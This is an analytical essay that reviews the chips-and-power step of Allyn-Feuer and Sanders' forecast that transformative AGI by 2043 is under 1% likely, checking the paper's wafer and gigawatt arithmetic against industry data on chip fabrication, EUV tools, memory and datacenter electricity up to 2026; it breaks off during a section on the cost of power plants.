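# Ted Sanders on chip fabrication and power supply as limits on AGI by 2043

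## What is the chips-and-power step, and how do the authors reach 46%?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of work people do. Running it at scale would take large numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, though nobody knows how much of either. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) multiplied the chances of ten events to estimate a 0.4% chance that AGI will be doing a large share of the world's work by 2043. One of the ten events is that the world builds enough chip factories and power plants in time, which they gave a 46% chance.

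The paper was their entry in a contest on AI forecasts that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, was holding. The judges had published their own estimates for AGI by the start of 2043, which ran from about 10% to about 45%. So the authors were telling the judges that even the most sceptical of them was too high by a factor of 25. (They conceded that this might not be the best way to win.)

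Sanders supplied the semiconductor background. For his Stanford PhD in applied physics, he studied technologies that might replace the silicon transistor. He then advised the heads of chip companies as a management consultant, and by 2023 he was a research engineer at OpenAI. The paper does not represent OpenAI's views. According to Uplimit's short biography, *Ted Sanders*, he did his consulting at BCG and also worked at Netflix. Allyn-Feuer has a PhD in bioinformatics and was directing AI products at the drug company GSK.

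The estimate depends heavily on how the authors define AGI. The contest defined it as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable work at about human cost or less. The authors call this transformative AGI, and they take "by 2043" to mean that it is already at work on a large scale by then. They also set a price of $25 an hour, which has to cover the computing, a robot body where the job needs one, and a share of the cost of training (building the model in the first place). This definition excludes a machine that outthinks every scientist but costs thousands of dollars an hour, as well as a cheap one that can't do manual jobs. The authors give production its own step because a workforce of hundreds of millions of these machines might need new factories, while a single machine wouldn't.

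### The ten steps

| Step | Chance, given the steps above it |
|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power scales up massively | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
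| AI-caused delay does not derail it | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Each figure is a conditional probability, the chance of an event assuming that the events above it have happened. The 46% therefore applies to a world that already has the algorithms, cheap computing and robots, and where investors have every reason to build, rather than to the chip and power industries as they stood in 2023. The authors say their estimate without those assumptions is "substantially lower", but don't give a number. Critics have objected to multiplying steps like these.

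### From hours of work to wafers and gigawatts

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start with labour. About 5 billion people work a total of about 10 trillion hours a year. The authors take a tenth of that, a trillion hours, as their benchmark for a transformative workforce. A machine that is busy half the time works about 4,400 hours a year, so a trillion hours would take about 250 million machines. A "machine" here means whatever hardware does one person's work, which could be part of a giant chip or a thousand small chips wired together. As a cross-check, they also estimate the hours from economic output. A tenth of a $200 trillion world economy, at $25 an hour, is 800 billion hours, which they convert to 400 million machines. This number is larger mostly because it assumes each machine runs only during office hours, or about 2,000 hours a year.

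The next quantity is the computing each machine needs, measured in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. The authors think a human brain does the equivalent of 1e20 to 1e21 FLOPS (1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros), which is higher than most estimates. On any chip they expect by 2043, that much computing would cost far more than $25 an hour. So if the price step has succeeded, AGI must need much less computing than a brain. They settle on 1e16 to 1e18 FLOPS per worker, roughly a thousandth of the brain figure.

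For hardware, the authors start with Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. Its advertised maximum is 4e15 FLOPS. They cut this to 1e15, halving it once because real workloads leave a chip idle about half the time and again because the maximum assumes a shortcut for data full of zeros. They also count 2 kilowatts per chip, rather than the 700 watts the chip itself draws, to allow for cooling and the surrounding equipment.

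They then imagine a 2038 chip, the "X100", which does 100 times as much computing for the same money and power, or 1e17 useful FLOPS. This assumption is generous, since they had given an improvement that large a 48% chance. They assume an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour at scale, so an X100 would too. A worker that needs 1e18 FLOPS would need ten X100s, which would cost $25 an hour and use up the whole budget on chips alone.

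In a case from the middle of the range, one worker needs 1e17 FLOPS, which is exactly what one X100 provides, so 250 million workers need 250 million chips. At the paper's figure of about 50 large chips per wafer (the silicon disc on which factories make them), that takes 5 million wafers. At 2 kilowatts each, the chips draw 500 gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor, and by the paper's figure, 500 GW is about what the whole United States generates.

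The authors' own results for the two ends of the range, and for training, are these:

| Use of X100 chips | Chips | Wafers | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing 10% of world labour, low case (1e16 FLOPS per worker) | 20 million | 300,000 | 30 GW |
| Doing 10% of world labour, high case (1e18 FLOPS per worker) | 2 billion | 30 million | 3,000 GW |
| Training, low case | 1 million | 20,000 | 2 GW |
| Training, high case | 50 billion | 1 billion | 100,000 GW |

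The labour rows are a bit lower than the worked case implies (their midpoint is 3 million wafers and 300 GW). The authors seem to have left out one of the two halvings when they filled in the rows. The difference hardly matters when the uncertainty runs to factors of a hundred or more.

The most extreme numbers come from training. The authors assume one full training run per billion hours of work, or a thousand runs a year, and they think each run could take from 1e27 to 1e32 operations. The range is this wide because they estimated the same quantity in two ways and got very different answers. The first estimate multiplies the computing they attribute to a brain by thirty years of experience, which gives about 1e30 operations. The second starts from an estimate by the chipmaker Cerebras for training a model with as many connections as a brain. The authors multiply it by 1,000 because real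 neurons are more complicated than artificial ones, by 10,000 because a person takes in more data than Cerebras assumed, and by 10 to remove a saving they thought unrealistic. That gives nearly 1e35. They then divide both answers by 1,000, because in the worlds they are considering AGI needs only a thousandth of the brain's computing. A reader who doubts the multiplier for neurons can divide the top of the range by 1,000, and one who doubts the multiplier for data can divide it by 10,000.

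The authors twice put the highest training case at 10,000 GW in the text, but their table lists 100,000 GW. The table is right, since 50 billion chips at 2 kilowatts each would draw 100,000 GW. The error matters because the authors seem to have used the smaller figure in their final calculation.

### Seven levels of need

The authors divide this range into seven levels of need rather than choosing a single best guess. Each main level is ten times the one before, and there is an open-ended level at each end. They give each level a one-in-seven chance of being the true one, then guess how likely the world is to meet it.

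| Wafers needed | Power needed | Odds of enough wafers | Odds of enough power | Joint odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | Under 1 GW | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 1 GW | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 1 million | 10 GW | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| 10 million | 100 GW | 50% | 67% | 34% |
| 100 million | 1,000 GW | 10% | 33% | 3% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 GW | 5% | 5% | under 1% |
| Over 1 billion | Over 10,000 GW | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |

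The authors call their odds "rough guesses", based on how fast production would have to grow. If chips last five years, a stock of 10 million wafers requires 2 million wafers a year. That is about 100 times what the authors thought Nvidia was using in early 2023, and they give a roughly 50% chance of reaching it.

Every row has the same weight, so the authors take simple averages. The wafer column averages 51% and the power column 57%. For the joint odds, they multiply the wafer and power figures in each row (for instance, 50% times 67% is 34%) and average the results, which gives 46%.

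The authors reach 46% rather than 29%, the product of 51% and 57%, because the needs for wafers and power go together. If AGI needs few chips, it also needs little electricity, so both needs are easier to meet in the same cases. The authors recognise that chips and energy efficiency might improve at different rates, but they link the two needs for simplicity, which seems reasonable.

They don't do the same for success. Within a row, they multiply the two probabilities as if success with fabs (chip factories) were independent of success with power plants. That seems too pessimistic, because a world with the money and will to build the fabs would probably be better than average at building the power plants. If the two were perfectly correlated, the joint probability in each row would be the lower of the two figures and the average would be about 51%, so assuming independence lowers the estimate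 by five points at most.

The 10,000 GW slip matters more. At 50 chips per wafer and 2 kilowatts per chip, a wafer's worth of chips draws 100 kilowatts. Ten million wafers therefore need 1,000 GW, but the table lists only 100 GW for them. In every row, the power is a tenth of what the authors' own conversion implies. If you pair each number of wafers with the power its chips would draw, and keep the authors' odds for that much power, the step's probability falls from 46% to about 38%.

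The bottom of the table creates a problem in the other direction. The last two rows hold two sevenths of the weight and have almost no chance of success, so even if the first five rows were certain to succeed, the step's probability would reach only about 71%. Good news about fabs or power plants could not raise it further unless the news also changed how many chips and how much power AGI was likely to need.

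It isn't clear that those two rows should count as much as they do. A billion wafers are needed only in the highest training case, where one training run costs about $700 billion by the paper's own figures, even on the better hardware. Each run supports a billion hours of work, so training alone adds $700 to the price of an hour, while the all-in limit is $25. Earlier in the paper, the authors avoid this problem by assuming that one model does tens of billions of hours of work, but they don't carry that assumption over to the chip estimate. Without it, AGI would be far too expensive in these cases however many fabs there were. If the price step is supposed to have settled the question of cost, these cases shouldn't be in the table. The other five rows average 64%.

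With both corrections, the step's probability is 54%. So 46% is a reasonable summary of what the authors believed, but partly because one error raises the estimate and the other lowers it.

### What the step does to the total

The chips-and-power estimate makes little difference to the headline forecast. The first four steps already multiply to 2.3%, so the authors give transformative AGI a nearly 98% chance of failing before chips and power are considered. The chips-and-power step then roughly halves what is left. Raising it to 100% would increase the final forecast from 0.4% to about 0.87%, and any value between 38% and 64% keeps the forecast between 0.3% and 0.6%. The price step has a much larger effect, since raising it to 100% would increase the forecast to 2.5%.

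The authors think the world could eventually make a billion wafers and build thousands of power plants, but they doubt it will do so by 2043. When they redo the forecast for 2100, they raise the chips-and-power step from 46% to 99%, and they compare doubting it to arguing in 1880 that nobody could ever make enough cars to put one in every home. Their overall chance of transformative AGI by 2100 is 41%, about a hundred times their estimate for 2043. Chips and power account for only a factor of two in that increase. Much of the rest comes from the price step, which rises from 16% to 75%, and from the step about fast learning, which they drop because there would be time to train AGIs slowly.

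The paper has no figure for the years just after 2043. Asked about 2053 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, Sanders guessed 3%, "without much thought", and the first advantage he listed for the extra decade was time to build fabs. The guess is weak evidence, but it shows that he thought the odds were rising steeply around the deadline. The X100 is a 2038 chip, which leaves five years to produce as many as AGI needs, and the authors estimate that a new fab takes three to five years to build.

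## How fast can chip production grow?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that the wait for chips gets longer as the order gets bigger. In their illustration, anyone can rent ten AI chips from a cloud company in seconds. A thousand take weeks or months, because the cloud company has to buy and install them. Getting 100,000 takes months to years, because Nvidia has to get more production from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. For 10 million, TSMC has to build new fabs, which takes three to five years. A billion would also require more engineers, more firms that can build fabs and more fab machines. Much of this could happen in parallel, but a company can't make more fab machines until it has the machines that make their parts.

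Their main evidence is the car-chip shortage of 2020–2023. Carmakers cancelled chip orders when sales collapsed at the start of the pandemic, and when buyers came back sooner than expected, there weren't enough chips. In 2021 the shortage cut car production by about 11 million vehicles and carmakers' revenue by about $210 billion. Cars account for only about a tenth of the chip market and don't need the most advanced chips, yet chipmakers couldn't meet the demand in under three years. In late 2022 some fab machines had lead times of 24 to 30 months.

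The shortage shows that chip supply can lag demand for years, but it is weaker evidence about how fast chipmakers could build fabs in an AI boom. The $210 billion was the carmakers' loss, and a chipmaker that built a new fab would have collected only a small part of it. The chipmaker would also have been building for customers who had just cancelled their orders.

The paper's argument about lithography is harder to rebut. Advanced fabs print the finest layers of a chip with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine is the size of a bus and costs about $200 million. By late 2022, ASML had made only about 150. It was producing about 15 a quarter and had orders for more than 100.

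### Two estimates of capacity

Sanders and his co-author estimate the world's chip production capacity in two ways. Their top-down estimate is based on reports of TSMC's and Samsung's output, which suggest about 2 million leading-edge wafers a year in 2022. Nvidia was using about 20,000 a year, or 1%. They lower Nvidia's share to 0.5% because it made some of its chips on an older process. In theory, Nvidia could increase production about 100-fold without any new fabs by taking over wafers that go to iPhones and laptops.

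They then project Nvidia's growth forward. Its datacenter revenue had risen ninefold in five and a half years, or about 50% a year. At that rate, it would grow from $16 billion a year in early 2023 to $36 trillion in 2042. At the same revenue per wafer, Nvidia would need about 50 million wafers a year, 25 times the world's 2022 output. The authors fairly call this scenario aggressive, since $36 trillion would be 18% of the world economy they expect by then.

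Sanders and his coauthor say that even 50 million wafers a year would fall about twentyfold short of their highest estimate of need, but this compares annual production with a total stock of one billion wafers. They assume elsewhere that chips last five years, so maintaining that stock would take 200 million wafers a year, and the shortfall is fourfold.

The bottom-up estimate starts from the EUV tool, which processes about 160 wafers an hour and runs 84% of the time. Each advanced wafer has to go through about 20 times, so one tool can finish about 60,000 wafers a year. Sanders and his coauthor say that if half of the world's 150 tools made AI chips, they would produce about 2 million wafers a year, and that this match with the top-down figure is a reason for confidence. But 75 tools at 60,000 wafers each would produce 4.5 million. Sanders and his coauthor also say that at 2 million wafers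 a year it would take 20 years to make one chip per person on Earth, but at 50 chips per wafer it would take about 80.

The 2 million may still be about right, because the authors' arithmetic error roughly cancels an optimistic assumption about speed. In a March 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said an EUV tool processes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. At that rate, 75 tools would make 2.2 million wafers a year.

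In their final table, the authors give a 50% chance of reaching 2 million wafers a year by the late 2030s. The world's leading-edge fabs together already made that many in 2022, so AI could reach that level just by reallocating existing capacity. New fabs become essential only at the next level, 20 million a year, which the authors give a 10% chance.

### The record since 2023

Nvidia has grown much faster than the 50% a year that the authors thought aggressive. At that rate, its datacenter revenue would have been about $54 billion a year by early 2026, but it made almost that much in a single quarter in late 2025. A year later, Nvidia reported quarterly datacenter revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110%. That is an annual rate of $430 billion, about six times the trend, which wouldn't reach that level until 2031. Nvidia expected its total revenue to rise from $115.8 billion that quarter to about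 $130 billion the next, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

Revenue overstates the growth in the number of chips, because Nvidia's newer chips cost more. Wafers are a better measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimated in March 2026 that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2025. World supply was 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, so the four used about 400,000. This is about 20 times the paper's figure for early 2023, although that figure covered only Nvidia.

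The fabs and their suppliers have grown much more slowly. In 2021 TSMC announced a plan to invest $100 billion over three years. According to figures given on the Dwarkesh Podcast, it then spent $30 billion, $30 billion and $40 billion in the three years to 2025, the same total. So its capital spending barely rose while Nvidia's sales grew rapidly. ASML fell behind its own plans. In late 2022 it aimed to reach a capacity of 90 EUV tools a year by 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*, but Dylan Patel put its 2026 capacity at about 70.

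| Measure | Around 2022–23 | Latest figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia datacenter revenue, per year | $16 billion | $430 billion (late 2026) | 27× |
| Leading-edge wafers for AI chips, per year | 20,000 (Nvidia only) | 400,000 (2025) | about 20× |
| World supply of leading-edge wafers, per year | 2 million | 3.2–3.5 million (2025) | 1.6–1.8× |
| EUV tools in existence | 150 | 250–300 (early 2026) | 1.7–2× |
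| EUV tools made per year | 55 | 70 (2026) | 1.3× |
| TSMC capital spending, per year | $33 billion (planned) | $40 billion (2025) | 1.2× |

World wafer supply and the number of EUV tools both grew by roughly 20% a year. The number of tools grew faster than ASML's yearly output because old tools keep working. This 20% rate is probably the best available measure of how fast the industry can expand, though it comes from a period when most of the industry wasn't trying to expand for AI.

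### Better chips, reallocated wafers and new fabs

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown weren't statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

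Most of the growth in computing power so far hasn't depended on building fabs for AI, so the authors' worry about fabs may still be justified even if computing power can grow 2.5-fold a year while wafer supply grows 20%.

Some of the growth in computing power came from better chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia sold 2.7 times as many AI chips in the last quarter of 2023 as a year earlier, but their total computing power rose 5.8-fold because buyers were moving to the faster H100. But between the third quarters of 2023 and 2024, the number of chips again rose 2.7-fold while computing power rose only 2.4-fold, since about a quarter of the chips were H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia designed for China. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, shipments of Google's TPU chips rose about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, while their computing power doubled.

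"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely" already assumes a hundredfold improvement in chips by 2038, so better chips make this step more likely only if they improve by more than that. Some of the improvement also comes from using more silicon in each package. Nvidia's B200 joins two large pieces of silicon, and a version of Rubin will join four.

The rest of the growth came from wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones, PCs and other products. AI companies mostly bought capacity that would have been built anyway, since a fab takes years to plan and build, and TSMC had announced its $100 billion plan well before ChatGPT came out. Phone makers didn't necessarily end up with fewer wafers, because the world made over a million more leading-edge wafers in 2025 than in 2022, and AI chips took about 400,000.

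AI chip companies could afford to pay more for wafers. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chip components reached $52 billion in 2025, of which only 13–14%, or about $7 billion, went on leading-edge logic (the processor itself). Even doubling the price of wafers would therefore have added little to the cost of an AI chip.

It isn't clear how much more leading-edge capacity AI can take from other products. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* called leading-edge logic a "softer constraint" in 2024 and 2025 because AI companies could outbid other buyers, but expected the constraint to tighten. Dylan Patel had said in March that there was no more phone and PC capacity to shift to AI. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia alone to hold about 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch was looking back at all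 3-to-5-nanometre wafers, while Patel was looking ahead, largely at the newest process and at memory. Reallocation helped raise AI's share of leading-edge wafers from about 1% to 12%, and at 2025 levels of supply it could provide at most another eightfold increase.

### What the memory shortage adds

Memory is a better test of the paper's argument than car chips, because the customers are AI companies with plenty of money. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. They also need advanced packaging to join the memory to the processor. Epoch AI found that the four big AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, so little was left to reallocate.

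Epoch estimates that TSMC's packaging capacity grew about fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but the constraint eased as the new capacity opened.

Memory production has been slower to expand. By Dylan Patel's account, memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. People who followed AI closely could see by 2024 that newer models would need much more memory, but prices took about a year to reflect this, and manufacturers took another three to six months to start building. A memory fab takes two years to build, so he didn't expect much new capacity until late 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI also expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix and for the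 EUV tools to go in them.

This is good evidence for the authors' timescale of three to five years. Dylan Patel says fabs in general take two to three years to build, which is a bit faster than the authors say. But manufacturers also take time to believe in the demand, and including that brings the delay close to four years.

The authors count only the wafers for the AI chips themselves, not those for memory. According to Dylan Patel, a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. By the authors' figures (50 chips per wafer and 2 kilowatts per chip), a gigawatt takes only 10,000 wafers. Patel's total probably includes the other processors and network chips that surround each AI chip. If future hardware uses silicon at the same rate, the authors have underestimated the number of logic wafers about sixfold, which would move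 their cases up by most of a row in their table.

### Could money buy more fabs?

The case for much faster growth is that fabs cost little compared with the value of the chips they make. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, a 2025 essay by the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, and a researcher at the AI Futures Project, calls this a "fab capex" overhang. TSMC had made $150 billion of capital investments in five years. The essay assumes that Nvidia used a fifth of TSMC's capacity and that the investments wear out over five years, so Nvidia was using up about $6 billion of them a year to make $200 billion in revenue. Patel and his co-author argue that Nvidia could pay for whole new generations of fabs if it wanted to.

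The gap has widened since. Nvidia's profit in the quarter to October 2026 was $65.3 billion, more than TSMC's capital spending in 2023 and 2024 combined. In September, Nvidia's board approved another $150 billion of share buybacks, as much as TSMC had invested in those five years. So Nvidia has the money, but it is returning much of it to shareholders.

Dylan Patel thinks it takes a long time to turn money into EUV tools. In the March interview, he expected ASML to go from about 70 tools in 2026 to 80 in 2027 and only a little over 100 by 2030, even with an aggressive expansion. One reason is that each tool needs about 18 extremely precise mirrors from the German company Zeiss, which he thought probably had fewer than a thousand people making them.

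He then worked out how much AI hardware the tools could support. A leading-edge wafer needs about 20 passes through an EUV tool, so the 55,000 wafers for a gigawatt of Rubin chips need 1.1 million passes. Memory and the other wafers raise the total to about 2 million. One tool can do about 590,000 passes a year, so producing a gigawatt of chips a year takes about three and a half tools. Adding the tools ASML is likely to build to the existing 250 to 300 would bring the total to about 700 by the end of 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year.

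The arithmetic is correct, but 200 gigawatts is a ceiling, and he didn't present it as a forecast. Reaching it would require every EUV tool in the world to be used for AI chips. The figure also includes the tools ASML delivers in 2030 as if they were already running, though reassembling and testing one takes many months. He left out improvements in the tools' speed, which would raise the figure. Later in 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he forecast about 30 gigawatts of new AI capacity for that year, 50 for 2027, 70 for 2028 and 90 to 100 for 2029.

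Even so, a ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year is equivalent to about 11 million 3-nanometre wafers. A quarter of that, nearly 3 million, would still be well above the 2 million a year that the authors gave a 50% chance of reaching by the late 2030s. About 95% looks more reasonable now, since reaching 2 million takes only a fivefold increase on 2025 in 13 years. But that change raises the probability of the whole chips-and-power step only from 46% to 50%, because the authors' odds for electricity stay the same.

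Reaching 20 million wafers a year is much less certain. If ASML's output stayed at 100 tools a year after 2030, there would be about 1,400 tools by the start of 2038. They could make about 22 million wafers a year, but only if all of them were used for AI and none wore out. To keep the number of tools growing by 20% a year, ASML would have to make more than 200 a year on average in the 2030s. Making 200 million wafers a year would take nearly 13,000 tools at today's speeds, so the paper's 5% chance of reaching that level seems generous, if anything.

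A lot therefore depends on how soon the suppliers start to expand. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer point out that the industry's planning forecasts are self-fulfilling. Dylan Patel describes a very similar problem, in which each supplier plans for slightly less than its customers want because it doesn't quite believe them. In the later interview he still expected about 100 EUV tools in 2030. He thought $10 billion for Zeiss would change things, but he didn't expect anyone to offer it before 2029. Even an expansion that began in 2029 would have nine years before 2038 and fourteen before 2043.

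## How fast can electricity supply grow, and who pays?

No single company limits the electricity supply the way ASML limits the supply of fab machines. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the odds of building enough power plants at 57%, slightly higher than their 51% for making enough wafers. Their odds for power fall from 95% if AI needs 10 GW to 33% if it needs 1,000 GW.

They first doubt that power plants can be built quickly enough. A nuclear plant takes about ten years to plan, approve, build and connect. A thermal plant, such as one that burns gas or coal, takes about four years to construct. Wind and solar farms take about two years, but they can't power a datacenter by themselves because it runs day and night. The 1,000 GW case would require building the equivalent of two more American power systems in ten to fifteen years, just for AI. The existing system took many decades to build.

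AI would also have to compete for electricity. The world uses energy at a rate of over 20,000 GW, and only about a third of that goes into making electricity. The authors expect that moving the rest off fossil fuels will take thousands of gigawatt-sized plants, not counting any built for AI.

Their optimistic case relies on solar power. When they wrote, the world was installing about 150 GW of panels a year, equivalent to about 30 GW of continuous output because the sun doesn't always shine. Installations were growing by more than 20% a year. If that growth continued for twenty years, new panels would add over 1,000 GW of continuous output a year by 2043.

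Solar has come fairly close to that path. In *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental energy policy adviser, expects solar output to grow by over 600 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year through 2030. That would add about 68 GW of continuous output each year. The authors' 20% trend would add an average of about 77 GW a year from 2026 to 2030.

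Ordinary growth in electricity use is also large compared with the paper's middle cases. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* forecasts that world consumption will rise from 28,600 TWh in 2025 to 30,700 TWh in 2027, which is about 120 GW of extra continuous demand each year. So 100 GW for AI is less than one year's growth in total demand. Competing demand is a much stronger worry at 1,000 GW, which is over eight years of growth at that rate.

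### Turbines, grids and building times

The authors' estimate of four years for a thermal plant now looks too short, at least for gas. GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, had a backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, as Martucci reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026). A buyer who reserved a turbine then would wait about five years before installing it.

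*Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Sonal Patel, 2026) reports that GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are all expanding production, and that the Italian firm Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market. But these manufacturers have the same reason for caution as the chip industry's suppliers. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on the buildout, factories for turbines, transformers and switchgear take decades to pay off, so at normal profit margins they are worth building only if AI demand lasts for 10 to 30 years.

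Grid connections are a problem too. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) gives connection delays as one of the IEA's main reasons for expecting slower growth. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more than the grids can currently support, and the IEA doesn't expect them to build all of it.

Yet the largest datacenters have gone up quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks construction through satellite images and permits, estimates that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 site in 122 days, against an estimate of two years. Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, planned to reach 1.2 GW in 2026, two years after construction began. By November 2026 the site had about 824 megawatts (MW) for computing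 hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). With cooling and other overheads at the rate Epoch usually assumes, the total is about 1.15 GW, so Abilene was close to schedule.

A datacenter can open in two years, even though a gas plant takes four or more, partly because developers don't wait for a grid connection. Abilene's plan was to start on gas generators at the site and connect to the grid later, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Some datacenters can also get power sooner by agreeing to cut their use when demand peaks, which might be 1% to 5% of the time.

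Developers also build where power is easiest to get, such as Texas, which has plenty of gas and relatively few regulatory hurdles. They can do this because AI datacenters don't have to be near their users. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand words.

Some of this speed may not last. AI companies increased their chip supply partly by taking wafers from other products, and they have done something similar with power, as in the planned reopening of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Closed plants and easy sites are limited, and developers who need new turbines have to wait for them. The two-year building times are good evidence of how fast companies can build datacenters, but weaker evidence of how fast anyone could build the power plants to supply 1,000 GW.

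### Does the power have to be in one place?

The authors thought it might be "monumentally difficult" to bring 10 to 100 GW to a single metropolitan area or state-sized region. Nobody has attempted anything close to that. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 but is still only about 1 GW. The site figures below are Epoch's estimates of power for computing hardware. The sites' total consumption would be perhaps 20% to 40% higher. The planned total for Stargate, OpenAI's programme with Oracle and SoftBank, comes from Quartz (2026).

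| Project | Operating in November 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1.04 GW | 1.93 GW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 0.95 GW | 1.53 GW in 2027 |
| Stargate (OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank) | 0.82 GW at Abilene, its largest operating site | about 7 GW, towards a target of 10 GW |

The largest site Epoch expects is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, at 2.26 GW in 2028. At that pace, the largest site's capacity would double in about sixteen months rather than ten. Epoch counts only sites where construction has started, though, so a bigger one could still appear. The five largest planned sites total about 9 GW and are in five different states.

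Spreading out like this works well for running AI models. A workforce of 250 million machines, like a human workforce, wouldn't need to be in one region. Training is harder to split up, because the chips working on one model have to exchange data constantly. Epoch thinks single sites are growing fast enough that companies won't need to split training runs for a couple of years, and that splitting a run across several sites would be possible but less reliable. Most of the training cases that would need hundreds of gigawatts in one place would cost too much anyway. So concentration seems a smaller obstacle than the authors feared.

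Supplying the power would be harder if datacenters were concentrated in a few countries. Epoch expects American AI datacenters to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. It estimates that 30 GW is about 5% of average generation in the United States and 2.5% in China, but about half in France and 90% in Britain. If a rule kept AGI inside the United States, providing 100 GW would be manageable, but providing 1,000 GW would mean tripling the country's electricity supply.

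### From terawatt-hours to the paper's rows

In November 2026 the IEA warned that datacenters could double their electricity use by 2030 and strain grids (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). The IEA projects that they will use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, up from about 485 TWh in 2025. Asianet Newsable attributes about three quarters of the increase to AI.

The paper gives power in gigawatts, so the figures need converting. The increase is 515 TWh a year, and three quarters of that is about 386 TWh. A gigawatt running all year produces 8.76 TWh, so AI would add about 44 GW of average load, which is between the paper's 10 GW and 100 GW rows. That excludes existing use. Epoch AI put AI's worldwide use at "tens of gigawatts" in July 2026, so the world has already passed the 10 GW row, and the IEA's projection implies a total of more than 50 GW for AI in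 2030.

The IEA may well be too cautious. Its projected doubling in five years means growth of about 16% a year, slightly slower than the 17% that its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) gives for 2025, even though spending on datacenters has risen much faster. The agency kept its projection close to the one it made in 2025 because of bottlenecks in energy and technology supply.

Other forecasts look higher than the IEA's 1,000 TWh, which is an average load of 114 GW. The consultancy McKinsey projects 156 GW of datacenter demand in 2030, according to The Information. If that figure means capacity, the two forecasts agree as long as datacenters run at a bit under three quarters of their capacity on average. Dylan Patel's forecasts are much higher, adding up to about 240 GW of new AI capacity from 2026 to 2029, which would be over 140 GW of average load even at 60% use. He starts mainly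 from the supply of chips, while the IEA puts more weight on the supply of power. If both are right about those supplies, many expensive chips will sit idle for lack of power.

AI would pass 100 GW before 2030 on Patel's numbers, and around 2034 on the IEA's if growth continued at the same rate. Both dates are years before 2043, so the paper's 67% estimate for reaching 100 GW now looks too low, and something like 95% seems more reasonable. Together with the higher odds for wafers suggested earlier, that would raise the probability of the chips-and-power step from 50% to about 54%.

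I would be much more reluctant to change the 33% estimate for 1,000 GW, which is nearly a third of all the electricity the world used in 2025. Reaching 1,000 GW by 2043 would take growth of roughly 20% a year after 2030 on Patel's path, or nearly 30% a year after 2034 on the IEA's. This row also matters more than the paper's table suggests, because the table's power column contains a tenfold error.

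### The trillion-dollar objection

The authors estimate that generating capacity typically costs $1 to $10 per watt and that a rush to build would push prices up. They conclude that 100 GW of plants "could easily cost $1T", far more than any previous private investment. That figure uses the top of their range; at $1 per watt, the same plants would cost $100 billion. They doubt that one company could raise $100 billion or $1 trillion for a speculative venture. They expect investors to prefer gradual growth, as with self-driving cars, where nobody spent $1 trillion putting fleets everywhere at once.

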